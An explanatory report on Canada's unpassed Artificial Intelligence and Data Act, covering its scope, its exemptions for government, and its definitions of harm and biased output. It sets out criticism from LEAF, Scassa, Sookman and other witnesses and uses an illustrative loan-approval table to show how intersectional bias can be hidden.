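# Harm and Biased Output in Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: Definitions, Duties and Criticism

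## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and whom did it exempt?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector, which Parliament never passed. It would have required businesses to reduce the risks of "harm" and "biased output" from their AI systems. Harm meant physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property or financial loss. Biased output meant a decision, prediction or piece of content that treats a person worse, without justification, on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or disability.

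### From tabling to prorogation

The Liberal government tabled AIDA on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. The bill's other two parts proposed a new privacy statute for businesses that handle personal information and a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under it. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, pointed out that the government had given no public notice of AIDA and held no public consultation. The only talks they knew of were with the government's own AI advisory council, and those left no public record. In March 2023 the industry department published a "companion document" explaining how it meant the Act to work, but the document had no legal force.

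The House of Commons approved the bill at second reading, the vote on a bill's principle, on 24 April 2023, as openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) records. It then went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which heard witnesses and took written briefs. On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent INDU a long set of amendments and a guide to them from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. "It is pivotal that we pass AIDA now," Champagne wrote, warning that AI systems would otherwise go unregulated in Canada for many more years. The bill was still with INDU in January 2025, when it died because prorogation ended the session.

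### What the government has proposed since

Champagne's warning has proved correct so far, at least for a general AI law. The government introduced its main proposals in June 2026, in the last two weeks of a parliamentary sitting. They were a national AI strategy, a social media bill and a privacy bill, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*.

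The government now prefers to legislate topic by topic, so two accounts of its strategy, AI for All, can both be right even though they seem to conflict. Schmitz (2026), in *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*, reported a promise of new legislation over the next five years, while National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* found no commitment to any new AI law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) saw no sign in the strategy of another standalone act comparable to AIDA, and a lawyer interviewed for Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* would be surprised to see one. For now, according to that article, Canadians rely on a patchwork of privacy and human rights law, the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, provincial rules and court decisions.

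The privacy bill, C-36, is the nearest thing to a successor to C-27, but it leaves out AIDA. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), the omission was deliberate and reflects industry complaints that AIDA might have proved more restrictive than the European Union's AI Act. C-36 keeps a rule from the privacy half of C-27 that requires organisations to disclose their use of automated decision systems, but narrows it from systems that "could have a significant impact" on people to those that "could have a legal or similarly significant effect". WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private sector privacy law* notes that organisations would also have to explain such decisions to the people affected, but that the bill has no equivalent to AIDA's bias mitigation measures. A rejected loan applicant might therefore get an explanation, but the bill would not require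 the lender to look for bias in its model beforehand. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* attacks the bill for failing to deal with well-documented AI harms.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, comes closer to AIDA's concern with harm but covers a much smaller set of products, namely social media, livestreaming and adult content services and certain AI chatbots. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful behaviour and have emergency measures ready for users in crisis, while for social media services the bill lists seven categories of harmful content. Hiring and lending models are not among the services covered, and nothing in the government's description corresponds to biased output.

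Neither bill is law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on C-34 and would turn to amendments in the new year. C-36 was still waiting for its second-reading debate in the summer of 2026, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). C-36 cannot take effect without C-34, whose new regulator would enforce it.

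### Which systems and which businesses

AIDA's scope depended first on its definition of AI. The tabled text, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022), defined an AI system as technology that processes "data related to human activities", at least partly on its own, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The definition covered systems that use genetic algorithms, neural networks, machine learning or "another technique".

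Tessono and colleagues feared that a company could avoid the Act by relabelling its product, for instance as statistics. The words "another technique" reduce much of that risk, but courts often read a catch-all at the end of a list as limited to things that resemble the items before it. The restriction to data about human activities seems to be the bigger gap. On the reading of Tessono and colleagues, a system that works on data about technology or institutions would have fallen outside AIDA. A model that schedules bridge inspections from sensor readings might then contribute to someone's death without counting as an "AI system" under the Act. The November 2023 amendments would have dealt with both points by moving the definition closer to the OECD's, which mentions no particular technique or type of data and uses "inference" to separate AI from ordinary software.

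AIDA's regulatory duties were also limited to activity "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce". Canada's constitution gives Parliament power over trade across national and provincial borders and leaves most local business to the provinces. This limit would have exempted few software sellers, because most have customers in more than one province. It matters more for public bodies, which mostly don't engage in trade.

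Within that trade, a "person responsible" was anyone who designed, developed or made available an AI system, or managed its operation. If a Toronto firm built a recruitment tool and a Calgary firm ran it for clients, both would have been responsible for it. The text is less clear about whether an employer that merely bought the tool and followed its rankings "managed its operation".

The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF) is a national charity that works for gender equality through court interventions and submissions to Parliament. On its behalf, Kim and Thomasen (2023), in *Submission to The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on Bill C-27*, asked the committee to widen the category by naming people who train and test systems. Under the government's amendments, by contrast, obligations would have begun only when someone put a system on the market or into use, so a business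 would not have had to demonstrate compliance during research and development.

AIDA's main duties would have applied only to "high-impact systems", which the 2022 text did not define. Cabinet was to define them by regulation, without another vote in Parliament. Cabinet could also have decided what justified treating someone worse, and therefore what counted as biased output. The industry minister would have set other details, such as which records a business had to keep.

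Kevin Lamoureux, a Liberal MP, defended this design in the House on 7 March 2023 as by far the best way to keep up with a fast-changing technology. That is a fair reason to leave technical standards to regulations but a weaker reason to leave out the law's scope, since members of Parliament were voting on duties without knowing who would owe them. Tessono and colleagues added that any consultation on the regulations would have been at the minister's discretion. In his letter, Champagne conceded that the most consistent request from stakeholders and parliamentarians was for more clarity. His amendments would have written an initial list of high-impact uses into the Act, though cabinet could still have changed it.

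### The public bodies outside the Act

Section 3 of AIDA contained two exemptions. Under subsection 1, the Act would not have applied to any "government institution" as defined in the federal Privacy Act, which includes federal departments and agencies such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the Canada Border Services Agency.

Subsection 2 exempted products, services and activities that the defence minister directed or controlled, along with those controlled by the heads of two spy agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which handles signals intelligence. It applied no matter who supplied the product or service or carried out the activity. Cabinet could have added anyone else in charge of a federal or provincial department or agency. Both exemptions were from the whole Act, including its criminal offences.

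In the same March 2023 debate, the Conservative MP Brad Redekopp complained that the bill exempted the Government of Canada from the safeguards it imposed on companies. Kim and Thomasen made deleting section 3 the first of LEAF's six recommendations, and noted that a union of federal professionals had asked for the same change. Christelle Tessono also raised the exclusion of government in testimony to INDU. Another witness, Yuka Sai, told the committee that AIDA lacked substance on "government applicability", among other things (reproduced on openparliament.ca).

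LEAF's brief rested on two cases involving Clearview AI, a company whose software matches a photograph of a face against billions of images copied from websites. The RCMP had used the software. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview had broken federal and provincial privacy law. They also noted that facial recognition misidentifies people of colour, especially women, at significantly higher rates. In support, Kim and Thomasen cited a 2018 study of commercial gender classifiers, which were least accurate on dark-skinned women, and a 2019 follow-up that found Amazon's system had a 31.4% error rate on darker female faces.

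Those figures are old, and LEAF didn't want its case to depend on them. Kim and Thomasen argued that a more accurate tool still lets the police watch people they already watch too much.

The other case was *Barre v Canada*, which the Federal Court decided in 2022. Two Somali women had lost their refugee status after the government produced photographs said to match them with two Kenyan citizens. They alleged that the border agency had found the matches with Clearview. The immigration minister cited the Privacy Act in refusing to say how the agency had obtained the comparisons. The court held that the decision to strip the women of their status was unreasonable and faulted the tribunal for accepting the minister's reliance on that Act. As LEAF describes it, *Barre* is evidence of secrecy more than of a biased algorithm. The use of Clearview remained an allegation, which the minister's refusal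 to disclose made hard to test.

Tessono and colleagues saw "no legal or constitutional reason" to exempt federal institutions, and they thought the exemption contradicted AIDA's stated purpose of prohibiting conduct that may seriously harm individuals. Besides the RCMP's searches, they cited the defence department's use of two AI-driven hiring services, which had nothing to do with secrets or national security. The department would have been exempt from duties that AIDA could have imposed on a bank using the same kind of service.

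### How good was the government's answer?

In its guide to the November 2023 amendments, the department replied that government works in a different legal setting from business because the Charter already places stricter human rights obligations on it. Federal institutions were also subject to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. AIDA would still have covered the private companies that supply public bodies. It would have applied to any high-impact system that a company made available across a provincial or national border for use by police, courts or health authorities.

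The Charter point is true but doesn't address LEAF's complaint. Charter rights let people challenge what the state has already done to them, whereas LEAF wanted agencies to look for harm and bias before using a system and to tell the public what they found. In *Barre*, ordinary court review worked for the two women, but only after they had lost their status, and they had to litigate without knowing which tool the agency had used. AIDA would not have given them the details either, since it gave individuals no right to appeal a decision made with AI. But if it had covered the border agency and the system had been high-impact, it would have required a public description of the system, and the women would at least have known that such a tool existed.

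The Directive is the stronger part of the answer because it deals specifically with automated decisions, but it is a policy that the Treasury Board can rewrite without going to Parliament. Tessono and colleagues objected that it applied only to certain federal institutions, had numerous gaps and gave individuals no recourse. Kim and Thomasen welcomed its guidance but asked for "further legal scaffolding".

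The point about suppliers is a strong one. Clearview sold across a border, so AIDA could have required it to assess and reduce the risks of its product if facial recognition counted as high-impact, as the amendments proposed. But the RCMP would have had no duties under the Act for its own decision to run the searches, and a system that a department built for itself would have had no supplier to regulate. The point also doesn't apply to subsection 2, which exempted the product itself. A system made by a private contractor would have been outside the Act if it was under the defence minister's control. Cabinet could have extended this exemption to other agencies by regulation.

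LEAF's proposal to delete section 3 would have removed the express exemption, but AIDA's duties would still have been tied to trade, and a border officer checking a refugee's photograph is not engaged in trade. Kim and Thomasen acknowledged this limit and told INDU that government uses of AI would need additional regulation as well.

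## What counted as harm?

AIDA would have required the businesses it covered to look for risks of "harm". Section 5(1) limited the term to three kinds of harm to "an individual": physical or psychological harm, damage to property, and economic loss.

### Three kinds of loss to an individual

The first part of the definition covered both physical and psychological harm. A triage system that sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue causes physical harm. For psychological harm, Kim and Thomasen gave a real case in LEAF's brief. In 2023, an American eating disorder charity replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, and an activist who tried it found that its advice included the things that had led to their own illness. LEAF praised the drafters for including psychological harm.

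Under the second part of the definition, a delivery robot that reversed into a parked car would have caused harm if the car belonged to an individual, but probably not if it belonged to a rental company or a city, because AIDA used "individual" to mean a human being. Its penalty clauses, in the copy on Digital Policy Alert, set one fine for an individual and another for "a person who is not an individual", such as a corporation.

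The third part of the definition covered economic loss to an individual. If a bank's fraud detection system wrongly froze a customer's account and the customer paid a late fee on the rent as a result, that fee would have counted. An incorporated shop with a frozen account would not have suffered "harm", but its owner might have if the shop's losses reduced the owner's income.

No part of the definition set a minimum, so a five-dollar late fee counted as harm, as did the loss of a house. Some duties and powers elsewhere in the Act depended on "material", "serious" or "imminent" harm, but the basic duty to reduce risks did not. In *Government proposals to amend AIDA the challenges ahead part 2* (2023), the lawyer Barry Sookman complained that "any scintilla of potential harm" could in theory bring a system under regulation. He contrasted AIDA with the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which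 is concerned with "unreasonable" hazards that could kill people or damage their health. His complaint goes slightly too far, because regulations, not the definition of harm, were to decide which systems were high-impact. But once a system was classed as high-impact, the business would have had to consider trivial losses as well as grave ones, unless the regulations provided otherwise.

The definition also did not address how many people a system hurt. The industry department did so in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, explaining that harm may affect people separately or "broadly across groups of individuals", and that the impact is more severe in the second case. A billing error that costs 100,000 customers $20 each is worse than one that costs a single customer $20.

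On this view, harm to a group counts only as harm to many individuals, so there is no harm if no individual customer has lost anything. The department did include a passage on how AIDA would protect Canadians from "collective harms", but the only protection it described there was a requirement that businesses check their systems for bias. The department also expected the new AI and Data Commissioner, an official under the minister, to study the systemic effects of AI, but this research would have informed government policy without placing a matching duty on businesses.

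### What illustrators could have counted as harm

Illustration is a good test of these limits, because generative AI can harm illustrators both individually and as a trade. In *Generative AI Systems*, Blair Attard-Frost (2023) told INDU about Sam Yang, a Toronto artist who discovered that AI systems had used as many as 300 of Yang's copyrighted works to make derivative images for commercial use. Civitai, a platform where people share AI models, had run a contest to build the system that imitated Yang most accurately. Mark Gagne, an illustrator in Sudbury, found dozens of similar cases involving Gagne's own art.

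Suppose an image generator had counted as high-impact. If a client who would have hired Yang uses the imitation instead, Yang has suffered an economic loss. If the contest caused Yang real distress, that could be psychological harm.

Copying pictures to train a system is harder to fit under AIDA. The Act's duty was to reduce risks that could result from "the use of the system", and a developer copies the pictures before anyone uses it. LEAF wanted the duty to mention development as well. Copying also leaves the originals intact, so an unpaid licence fee looks more like economic loss than damage to property.

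Suppose a trade has 1,000 illustrators who each earn $40,000 a year, and image generators cut their average income by 5%. Together they lose $2 million a year. Much of this would have been harm under AIDA, because it is the sum of losses to individuals. A business would not have needed to know which illustrators would lose work, since the duty concerned risks.

With a dozen image generators on the market, a regulator would have struggled to prove that one company's product had caused an illustrator's lost income. Some illustrators would have lost clients anyway, and others may earn more by using the tools.

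Other losses would have stayed outside the definition even with perfect evidence, because it covered only harm to individuals. It would have excluded losses to an incorporated studio, or an illustrators' association's loss of bargaining power. If fewer young people learn to draw for a living, or a regional style dies out, a culture loses something, but it may be impossible to identify anyone who has lost money.

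The definition of harm was surprisingly wide in one respect, because it didn't require a loss to be unfair, whereas biased output had to be "without justification". Someone who loses customers to a cheaper competitor has suffered an economic loss, so on a literal reading almost any labour-saving system carried a risk of harm.

### Scassa's case against individual, quantifiable harm

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, made the fullest academic criticism of the definition in *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*. She argued that AIDA framed its risks as individual and quantifiable and so left out harm to groups.

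AIDA was risk regulation, which makes businesses reduce dangers beforehand and leaves compensation to other laws. Scassa drew on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who thinks this method works best on things a regulator can measure, such as how much of a chemical a factory releases. Applied to AI, it can make "harder-to-measure harms invisible". Scassa saw that danger in AIDA's references to economic loss, damage to property, and physical or psychological harm, which all suggest something that can be counted.

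Scassa also found the choice of words odd. One reason to prefer risk regulation to lawsuits is that harm from AI is often hard to quantify. Large privacy class actions had already failed in Canadian courts because plaintiffs could not prove harm or its cause. A definition that emphasizes measurable loss brings back some of the same difficulty.

Scassa gives the example of an automated system with racially biased results. A person who loses a job because of it suffers an individual harm. The community may also face continued poverty, alienation and disenfranchisement, which Scassa considered "every bit as important".

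The objection is more convincing about "individual" than about "quantifiable". Section 5(1) did not require harm to be quantified, and it included psychological harm, which is notoriously hard to measure. An effect that shows up only in statistics can also be harm to an individual. If a triage tool raises deaths from four to five in every thousand patients, it has caused a death, even though no family can tell whether it was their relative's. AIDA could have dealt with such deaths because it relied on businesses to test their systems rather than on victims to prove a case. Disenfranchisement is a harder case for the Act because it is partly a harm to the community as a whole, beyond its members' individual losses.

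Ottawa was already using wider wording than AIDA's. As Scassa pointed out, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making had federal institutions consider the rights and the health of "individuals or communities". It also covered the economic interests of communities and the sustainability of ecosystems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) went further in its framework for managing AI risks, with a list that runs from individuals and groups to "the environment, and the planet". AIDA's wording was narrower even though the industry department had said in the Government of Canada companion document that it designed the act's key definitions to align with norms such as NIST's.

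The comparison is limited, however, because NIST's framework is non-binding guidance and the Directive is an internal government policy. Broad language poses few problems in a document under which no company can be prosecuted, but AIDA would have made it an offence to fail to mitigate risks.

### Would LEAF's amendment have helped workers?

Kim and Thomasen, writing for LEAF, proposed replacement wording to the committee. They would have added "or identifiable group" after "individual" in the parts of the definition covering physical or psychological harm and economic loss. They would also have extended the part on property to cover collectively owned property, land or buildings held on behalf of a group, and public property and public spaces, so damage to the city's bus shelter would have counted as harm.

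They wanted the change in the Act itself so that cabinet could protect collective interests when it wrote the regulations. This was sensible because regulations can fill in a statute but cannot normally contradict it, and AIDA gave cabinet no express power to redefine harm.

Most of LEAF's examples concerned work. During a hotel strike in southern California in July 2023, a man signed up for a shift through an app, realised he was replacing a striker and refused to cross the picket line. The app suspended his account. The helpline staff at the eating disorder charity had recently voted to unionise when the chatbot replaced them.

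These cases support the amendment less than LEAF supposed, because the original definition already covered much of what happened. The man who lost access to shifts and the staff who lost their wages suffered economic loss as individuals. The definition left out the damage to the strike and the union. Kim and Thomasen feared that businesses would regard such shifts in power as outside their duty to mitigate harm, and under the 2022 wording the businesses would probably have been right.

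LEAF's amendment might not have covered groups such as hotel workers and illustrators. Its term "identifiable group" already has a meaning in Canada's Criminal Code, where the hate propaganda provisions use it for groups distinguished by characteristics such as race, religion and sex, but not occupation. A court that borrowed that meaning would have excluded these workers, so the amendment needed its own definition.

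Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about their communities, lands and cultures, is a better example of a collective interest. A developer who trains a model on recordings of an Indigenous language without the community's consent may not injure any speaker or take anyone's money, but the community still loses control of something it holds in common. The amendment might not have covered this loss, since it is unclear whether such data would count as "collectively owned property". Kim and Thomasen seem to have seen this difficulty, because they separately asked the committee and the minister to consult Indigenous groups on how the Act should deal with harm to data sovereignty.

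Attard-Frost listed human rights, intellectual property, workers and the environment as areas where AI can cause collective harm, and called the companion document's treatment of the subject "alarmingly weak". The Global Partnership on AI, an international body that Canada's industry department had helped create, had already published reports on AI's effects on workers and the climate. But Attard-Frost did not think a better definition would be enough, because the displacement of artists' labour went far beyond what the federal government could regulate through its power over trade. In the brief, Attard-Frost asked the government to withdraw AIDA until it had consulted the public.

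After the bill died, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) concluded in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that neither the original text nor the amendments addressed workers' rights. The workers they cite include freelance copywriters in Canada, customer service agents in the Philippines, and content moderators in poorer countries whose work for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok has traumatised them.

The definition in section 5(1) could have covered the moderators' trauma, which is psychological harm, because it did not require the individual to live in Canada. The main obstacle was that the duty to reduce risks applied to a system's "use", while someone who filters violent text out of training data suffers before anyone uses the finished system. Brandusescu and Sieber also describe how Uber sets pay with constantly changing formulas that draw on each driver's location and behaviour. Lost pay would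 have fitted the definition better, as economic loss, but a driver might never discover it without comparing pay across many drivers. Scassa's worry about harm that is visible only in aggregate applies here.

### Could businesses have applied a wider definition?

A business can prevent only the harm it can recognise. It can test how often a triage tool misjudges an emergency, but it would find it much harder to test whether its image generator has weakened a profession, and harder still to separate its own contribution from its competitors'. Withdrawing the product might be the only effective remedy. Because companies could be prosecuted, they could fairly ask for a definition that their compliance staff could apply, but LEAF left most of that detail to future regulations.

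The drafters could have defined harm clearly and still included harm to groups. Sookman, who wanted a narrower Act, cited draft wording for the EU's AI Act that defined a significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by its ability to affect "a particular group of persons". A Canadian version could have excluded five-dollar losses and still covered serious damage to a community.

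The government's November 2023 amendments instead changed several neighbouring definitions and left the definition of "harm" as it was. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) shows that the Act's purpose clause still referred to "serious harm to individuals or harm to their interests".

The industry department's guide to the amendments (ISED, 2023) said that cabinet would have to consider "social harms", and who might suffer them, whenever it revised the list of high-impact uses. The department had already put content moderation on the initial list because of its broad effects on society, while accepting that bias in such systems might have no immediate impact on any individual's health or livelihood.

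A business would also have had to assess a high-impact system's "adverse impacts", a phrase broad enough to include effects on society, but its duty to mitigate covered only risks of harm or biased output. Cabinet could have added image generators to the list because they were damaging illustration as a trade, and their makers would still have had no duty to protect the trade itself.

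## What counted as biased output, and what did witnesses want added?

AIDA's duty to reduce risks would also have applied to "biased output", whether or not it harmed anyone. If an insurer's high-impact system quoted a customer a higher price because of their religion, the quote could have been biased output even if the customer went elsewhere and paid less.

### Output that treats a person worse

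The definition of biased output in the tabled text, in Digital Policy Alert's copy, covered content, decisions, recommendations and predictions. A lender's system might predict that an applicant will default, recommend refusing the loan or refuse it itself, and any of these could have been biased. The definition would still have applied if an employee made the final decision, because the system's recommendation counted on its own.

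Biased output had to "adversely differentiate" in relation to an individual, which means treating someone worse than others, such as by setting a higher interest rate for them. The wording closely follows the Government of Canada's *Canadian Human Rights Act* (1985), which forbids businesses to "differentiate adversely" in providing services, housing and employment. AIDA's definition was wider in that it wasn't limited to a list of settings.

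The words "in relation to an individual" are difficult to apply to AI-generated content. Suppose an image generator draws a man whenever a user asks for a surgeon. The pictures repeat a stereotype about women, but it is hard to identify a particular woman whom the system has treated worse.

The definition covered systems that differentiated "directly or indirectly". A system differentiates directly if it lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman. It differentiates indirectly if it applies a rule that looks neutral but causes disadvantage. For example, a hiring tool that marks down every gap in employment may never use data on sex, but it will hurt mothers who took time off to raise children. The definition did not require the business to intend either result.

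AIDA took its prohibited grounds from section 3 of the Canadian Human Rights Act. They are race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, age, disability, genetic characteristics, marital status, family status and a past conviction with a pardon or record suspension. Pregnancy counts as sex, and refusing a genetic test counts as a genetic characteristic. Poverty and other convictions are not on the list. Because AIDA referred to section 3 instead of copying it, any ground Parliament later added there would normally have applied under AIDA too.

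The definition also covered differentiation on "a combination" of grounds, so a system that treated older women worse could have been biased even if it treated women and older people fairly overall. Section 3.1 of the Canadian Human Rights Act has a similar rule. The tabled text therefore already covered both indirect discrimination and combined grounds, though some of the criticism makes this easy to miss.

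### What made a difference acceptable

Worse treatment on a prohibited ground counted as biased output only if it was "without justification", a term cabinet was to define. In the Government of Canada companion document, the best guide to the government's intentions, the industry department suggested that a difference in treatment could be justified if it was "unavoidable" given the real-world factors behind a decision.

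The department used the example of income, which often correlates with race and gender but also bears on whether someone can repay a loan. A lender could have used income for that reason, but would have lost this justification if its system amplified the correlation or produced unfair results for specific individuals on a prohibited ground.

The department can't have meant "unavoidable" literally, because a bank can always avoid the effects of income by ignoring it and making more bad loans. It is harder to decide how much a business must give up to narrow a gap. Suppose a bank's best model approves white applicants 8 percentage points more often than Black applicants, while a simpler model narrows the gap to 3 points but raises defaults from 2% to 2.2%. The companion document has no test for whether the 8-point gap is unavoidable.

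Human rights law has a more developed test. Under section 15 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, a service provider needs a "bona fide justification" for treating someone worse, and an employer needs a "bona fide occupational requirement". The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *About the Act* explains that "bona fide" means in good faith. The business must also show that accommodating the people affected would cause it "undue hardship", considering health, safety and cost. To defend its better model, our bank would have to show that the extra defaults amounted to such hardship.

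Cabinet may set standards for undue hardship by regulation, but it must first publish its proposal and wait six months, and the Canadian Human Rights Commission must consult the public. AIDA required none of these steps for regulations defining justification, although the department promised in the companion document to allow 60 days for comments on draft regulations.

The other exception covered output whose "purpose and effect" were to prevent or reduce a group's disadvantage. For example, a bank might use a system that offers easier credit to Indigenous entrepreneurs. Other applicants would get worse terms on a prohibited ground, but the offers would not have been biased output if they actually reduced the group's disadvantage.

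Section 16 of the Canadian Human Rights Act is broader because it protects a program "designed to" reduce disadvantage, whereas AIDA would also have required results. That requirement would have stopped a business from using good intentions to excuse a system that helps nobody, but a bank starting a new program could not have known at first whether the exception applied. When Kim and Thomasen rewrote the definition for LEAF, they kept the government's wording of both exceptions.

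### How a combination of grounds can hide a gap

Suppose a bank's system decides 900 loan applications, with these invented results:

| Applicants | Applications | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| White women | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Black men | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The system approves 360 of 600 men and 180 of 300 women, or 60% of each group. It also approves 60% of both white and Black applicants. A bank that checked sex and race separately would find no gap, even though the system approves only 40% of Black women. The high approval rates for white women and Black men offset this low rate in the totals.

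The gap is evidence of biased output, and it is too large to attribute to chance. If Black women had the same 60% chance of approval as everyone else, the bank would expect about 60 approvals out of 100, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 50 or more than 70. Four approvals out of ten would give the same 40% rate but would be weak evidence of bias.

To judge whether the gap was unjustified, the bank would need to compare Black women with other applicants who have similar incomes, debts and repayment records. If the gap remains, the case for bias is much stronger. If it disappears, the system may be responding to real differences in the risk of default, and the question becomes whether the bank was justified in using those variables. Some of them may reflect earlier discrimination. For example, an applicant whom other banks wrongly refused will have a shorter credit history, so comparing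 her only with people who have equally short histories would hide part of the effect of those refusals.

The approval rates also don't show which of the 60 refusals were biased, and the definition concerned output about an individual. This problem would have mattered less under AIDA than in a lawsuit, as with the extra deaths from a faulty triage tool, and a 20-point shortfall is a good reason to investigate. White men's approval rate is also slightly below average, and since the grounds protect everyone, the bank should look into their results too.

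A bank that doesn't record race could not draw up this table. Under the Canadian Human Rights Act, collecting such information is not discriminatory if a business intends to use it for a special program under section 16. AIDA had no similar provision for businesses that wanted the data to test for bias.

### Were proxies already covered?

Kim and Thomasen's main complaint about the definition was that it did not explicitly mention proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected characteristic because they correlate with it. For example, an algorithm may label people as risky because of where they live, whom they know or their credit score. Kim and Thomasen thought that AIDA would "seemingly" not capture discrimination based on postal codes or social networks.

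Kim and Thomasen gave the example of a hiring tool that Amazon had to abandon. It had learned to score graduates of women's colleges lower and to favour words common in male engineers' résumés. They feared that AIDA might not cover such a case because the system had responded to words rather than to gender itself.

Thomasen took the complaint to INDU on LEAF's behalf. Thomasen's most urgent request in the opening statement, reproduced on openparliament.ca, was to expand the definitions of harm and biased output. Later in the hearing, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #99 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Thomasen added employment status and previous imprisonment to the list of possible proxies. Thomasen said that companies often discover bias only after journalists or the people affected expose it, and then say it was unforeseeable, and that a clear obligation would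 give companies a reason to hire people who could anticipate it.

The industry department had already taken the opposite view of the text, writing in the companion document that indirect differentiation includes differentiation through variables that act as proxies. The department's reading was more natural. A tool that penalises women's colleges differentiates indirectly on the ground of sex, and it is hard to see what "indirectly" would mean if it excluded that case.

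LEAF's wording would still have had some value, since a compliance officer who reads "proxy" in a statute knows to test postal codes. But Kim and Thomasen's own replacement text did not contain the word. It added "classification" and "categorization" to the kinds of output, which they said would capture sorting by proxy. A label such as "high risk" was probably already a prediction. If a label was not one of the four original kinds of output, the amendment had a gap, because AIDA defined an AI system by the same four kinds, and software that only classified people would not have met that definition.

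Listing proxies in the definition would not have resolved the harder disputes about when a gain in accuracy justifies using one. A postal code, for example, might improve a lender's predictions slightly while doing much more to separate Black applicants from white ones. The government's November 2023 amendments left the definition of biased output unchanged, adding neither LEAF's wording nor a test of justification.

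### Poverty, race and intersecting identities

LEAF also wanted to go beyond the grounds in human rights law. Kim and Thomasen proposed covering "other grounds that result in greater inequality and marginalization for the affected party", with poverty as their main example. A landlord's screening tool that rejects people on social assistance may disproportionately hurt women or disabled people, which AIDA could have covered indirectly. Without the added grounds, though, AIDA would not have covered a poor applicant who could not show a connection to a listed ground.

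But the proposed phrase was very broad. Almost any refusal of credit to a poor person increases inequality, so lenders would have had to justify a large share of their ordinary decisions. It would have been more precise to name the missing ground, as Quebec's human rights charter does with "social condition".

Other witnesses were less concerned with the list of grounds than with the place of equality in the bill as a whole. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 094* (2023), Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association asked for amendments recognising equality rights "in the face of data discrimination and algorithmic bias". LEAF wanted the preamble to mention substantive equality, which considers people's actual circumstances and results as well as whether the rules are the same for everyone. AIDA's purpose clause mentioned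 trade and serious harm but not discrimination. A reference to equality there would have created no new duty, but it could have guided cabinet and the courts in deciding what was justified.

In a brief to INDU dated 24 November, Bannerman, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked for an "intersectional lens" throughout Bill C-27 and for the phrase "groups with intersecting identities" where appropriate. AIDA's definition already covered combined grounds of discrimination, so their other proposals were more important. They wanted an independent regulator to set the requirements in public proceedings that included the groups most affected, and they wanted the analysis to cover cumulative harms.

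Cumulative harm is a good reason to consider systems together as well as individually. Suppose someone needs a job, a flat and a loan, and a separate biased system cuts the chance of getting each by 10%. If the three decisions are independent, the chance of getting all three falls by 27%, but each business would see only the 10% gap in its own decisions. In a related point reproduced on openparliament.ca, Brenda McPhail told INDU that AI can affect equality through systems that are not obviously high-impact, such as those that recommend what people see online.

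Six of the seven people who wrote the brief later discussed it in *Crafting an Intersectional Response to Bill C-27* (Smith, Akanbi and colleagues, 2025). They connected their experience to an old division in communication research between "administrative" work, which helps institutions do their jobs, and "critical" work, which questions the institutions themselves. They had done both in the brief, suggesting wording for the bill and also asking Parliament to delay AIDA for a full public consultation.

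In *Bill C-27, Artificial Intelligence Technology and Racial Bias*, a letter to INDU, the law professor Gideon Christian (2024) called the committee's lack of discussion of racial bias in more than 20 meetings "surprising and disheartening". Christian wrote that all documented false arrests in the United States arising from facial recognition had involved Black people, as had all Canadian cases in which refugees lost their status after the technology was used.

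Brian Masse, a New Democrat MP, had asked about bias related to race and ethnicity at the hearing with Thomasen, and LEAF's brief discussed errors in recognising darker faces. But these were short mentions, and Christian wanted race to be central to the study. Race was already a prohibited ground, so a new definition would have done little for the people in these examples. They had been harmed by police and border authorities, whose own use of AI was largely outside AIDA.

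### Should human rights law have dealt with it instead?

At the same hearing, Barry Sookman answered Masse's question by arguing that AIDA was the wrong law for addressing discrimination by algorithms. He said algorithms discriminate partly because developers train them on data from a society that already discriminates, so a single body, the Canadian Human Rights Commission, should deal with the whole problem. He argued that Parliament should equip the Commission to handle algorithms alongside "older discrimination".

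Sookman had developed the argument in an earlier blog post. Human rights law already applies to decisions made with AI, and it can provide remedies such as compensation or an order to stop a practice. AIDA would have set up a parallel regime. The two could have conflicted because cabinet's rules on justification would have applied only to biased output under AIDA. A bank might have satisfied those rules when it refused a customer and still lost a human rights case over the refusal.

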